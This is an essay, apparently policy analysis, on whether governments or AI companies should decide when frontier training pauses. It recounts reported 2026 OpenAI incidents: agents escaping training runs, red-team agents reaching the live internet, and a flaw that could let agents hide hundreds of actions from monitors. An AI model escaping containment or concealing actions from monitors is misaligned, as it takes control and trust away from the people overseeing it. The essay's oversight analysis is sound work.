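One fair argument for voluntary pauses is that OpenAI acted faster than any government. It paused training in August without being told to, while California filed its lawsuit 118 days after the company came forward. Regulators would also have struggled to investigate alone. OpenAI is using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of records, and METR's researchers could examine its agents only because the company gave them access.

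A government with the power to order a stop might not have used it. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that on 30 September Clayton rejected pausing development of more advanced models because other countries would continue. States also have money at stake. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but another attorney general might have hesitated.

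The objection that governments would act too slowly is strongest for the escape on 20 September. California alleges that OpenAI detected it within minutes but let the run continue for two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. No official could have read a report, understood it and issued an order much sooner. A licence could avoid this delay by requiring any run to stop automatically when monitors detect an escape, just as a reactor's licence requires a shutdown after certain leaks.

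The case for state control is stronger once a pause has begun, because the company otherwise decides alone when the danger has passed. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and the next escape came 23 days later, in a training run that the company had supposedly made more secure. OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says that pause lasted 11 days and California says five, probably because OpenAI counts from the escape and California from the public announcement.

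OpenAI used the pause to test its defences. It had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet. It then repaired the weaknesses they had found, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. But on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. If OpenAI had needed a regulator's consent, the regulator could have made it wait until the groups had verified them.

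A company's finances also affect how long it can afford to wait. OpenAI's review costs more than $180 million a year at the current rate, and every week without training gives its rivals time to catch up. A developer short of cash or about to lose a large customer would find it harder to stop. Its managers could still honestly believe their safeguards were good enough, as the nuclear regulator's staff did at Davis-Besse.

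It is too early to tell whether the repairs have worked. On 16 October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated critical and had not discovered or disclosed for months (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). An escape in October might therefore still be unknown. In November, the company agreed to give four outside research groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. The business news site Inc. Russia (2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

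OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk, and it is the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for the launch. No American law required OpenAI to show an official that it had solved the problem that held back GPT-6.1.
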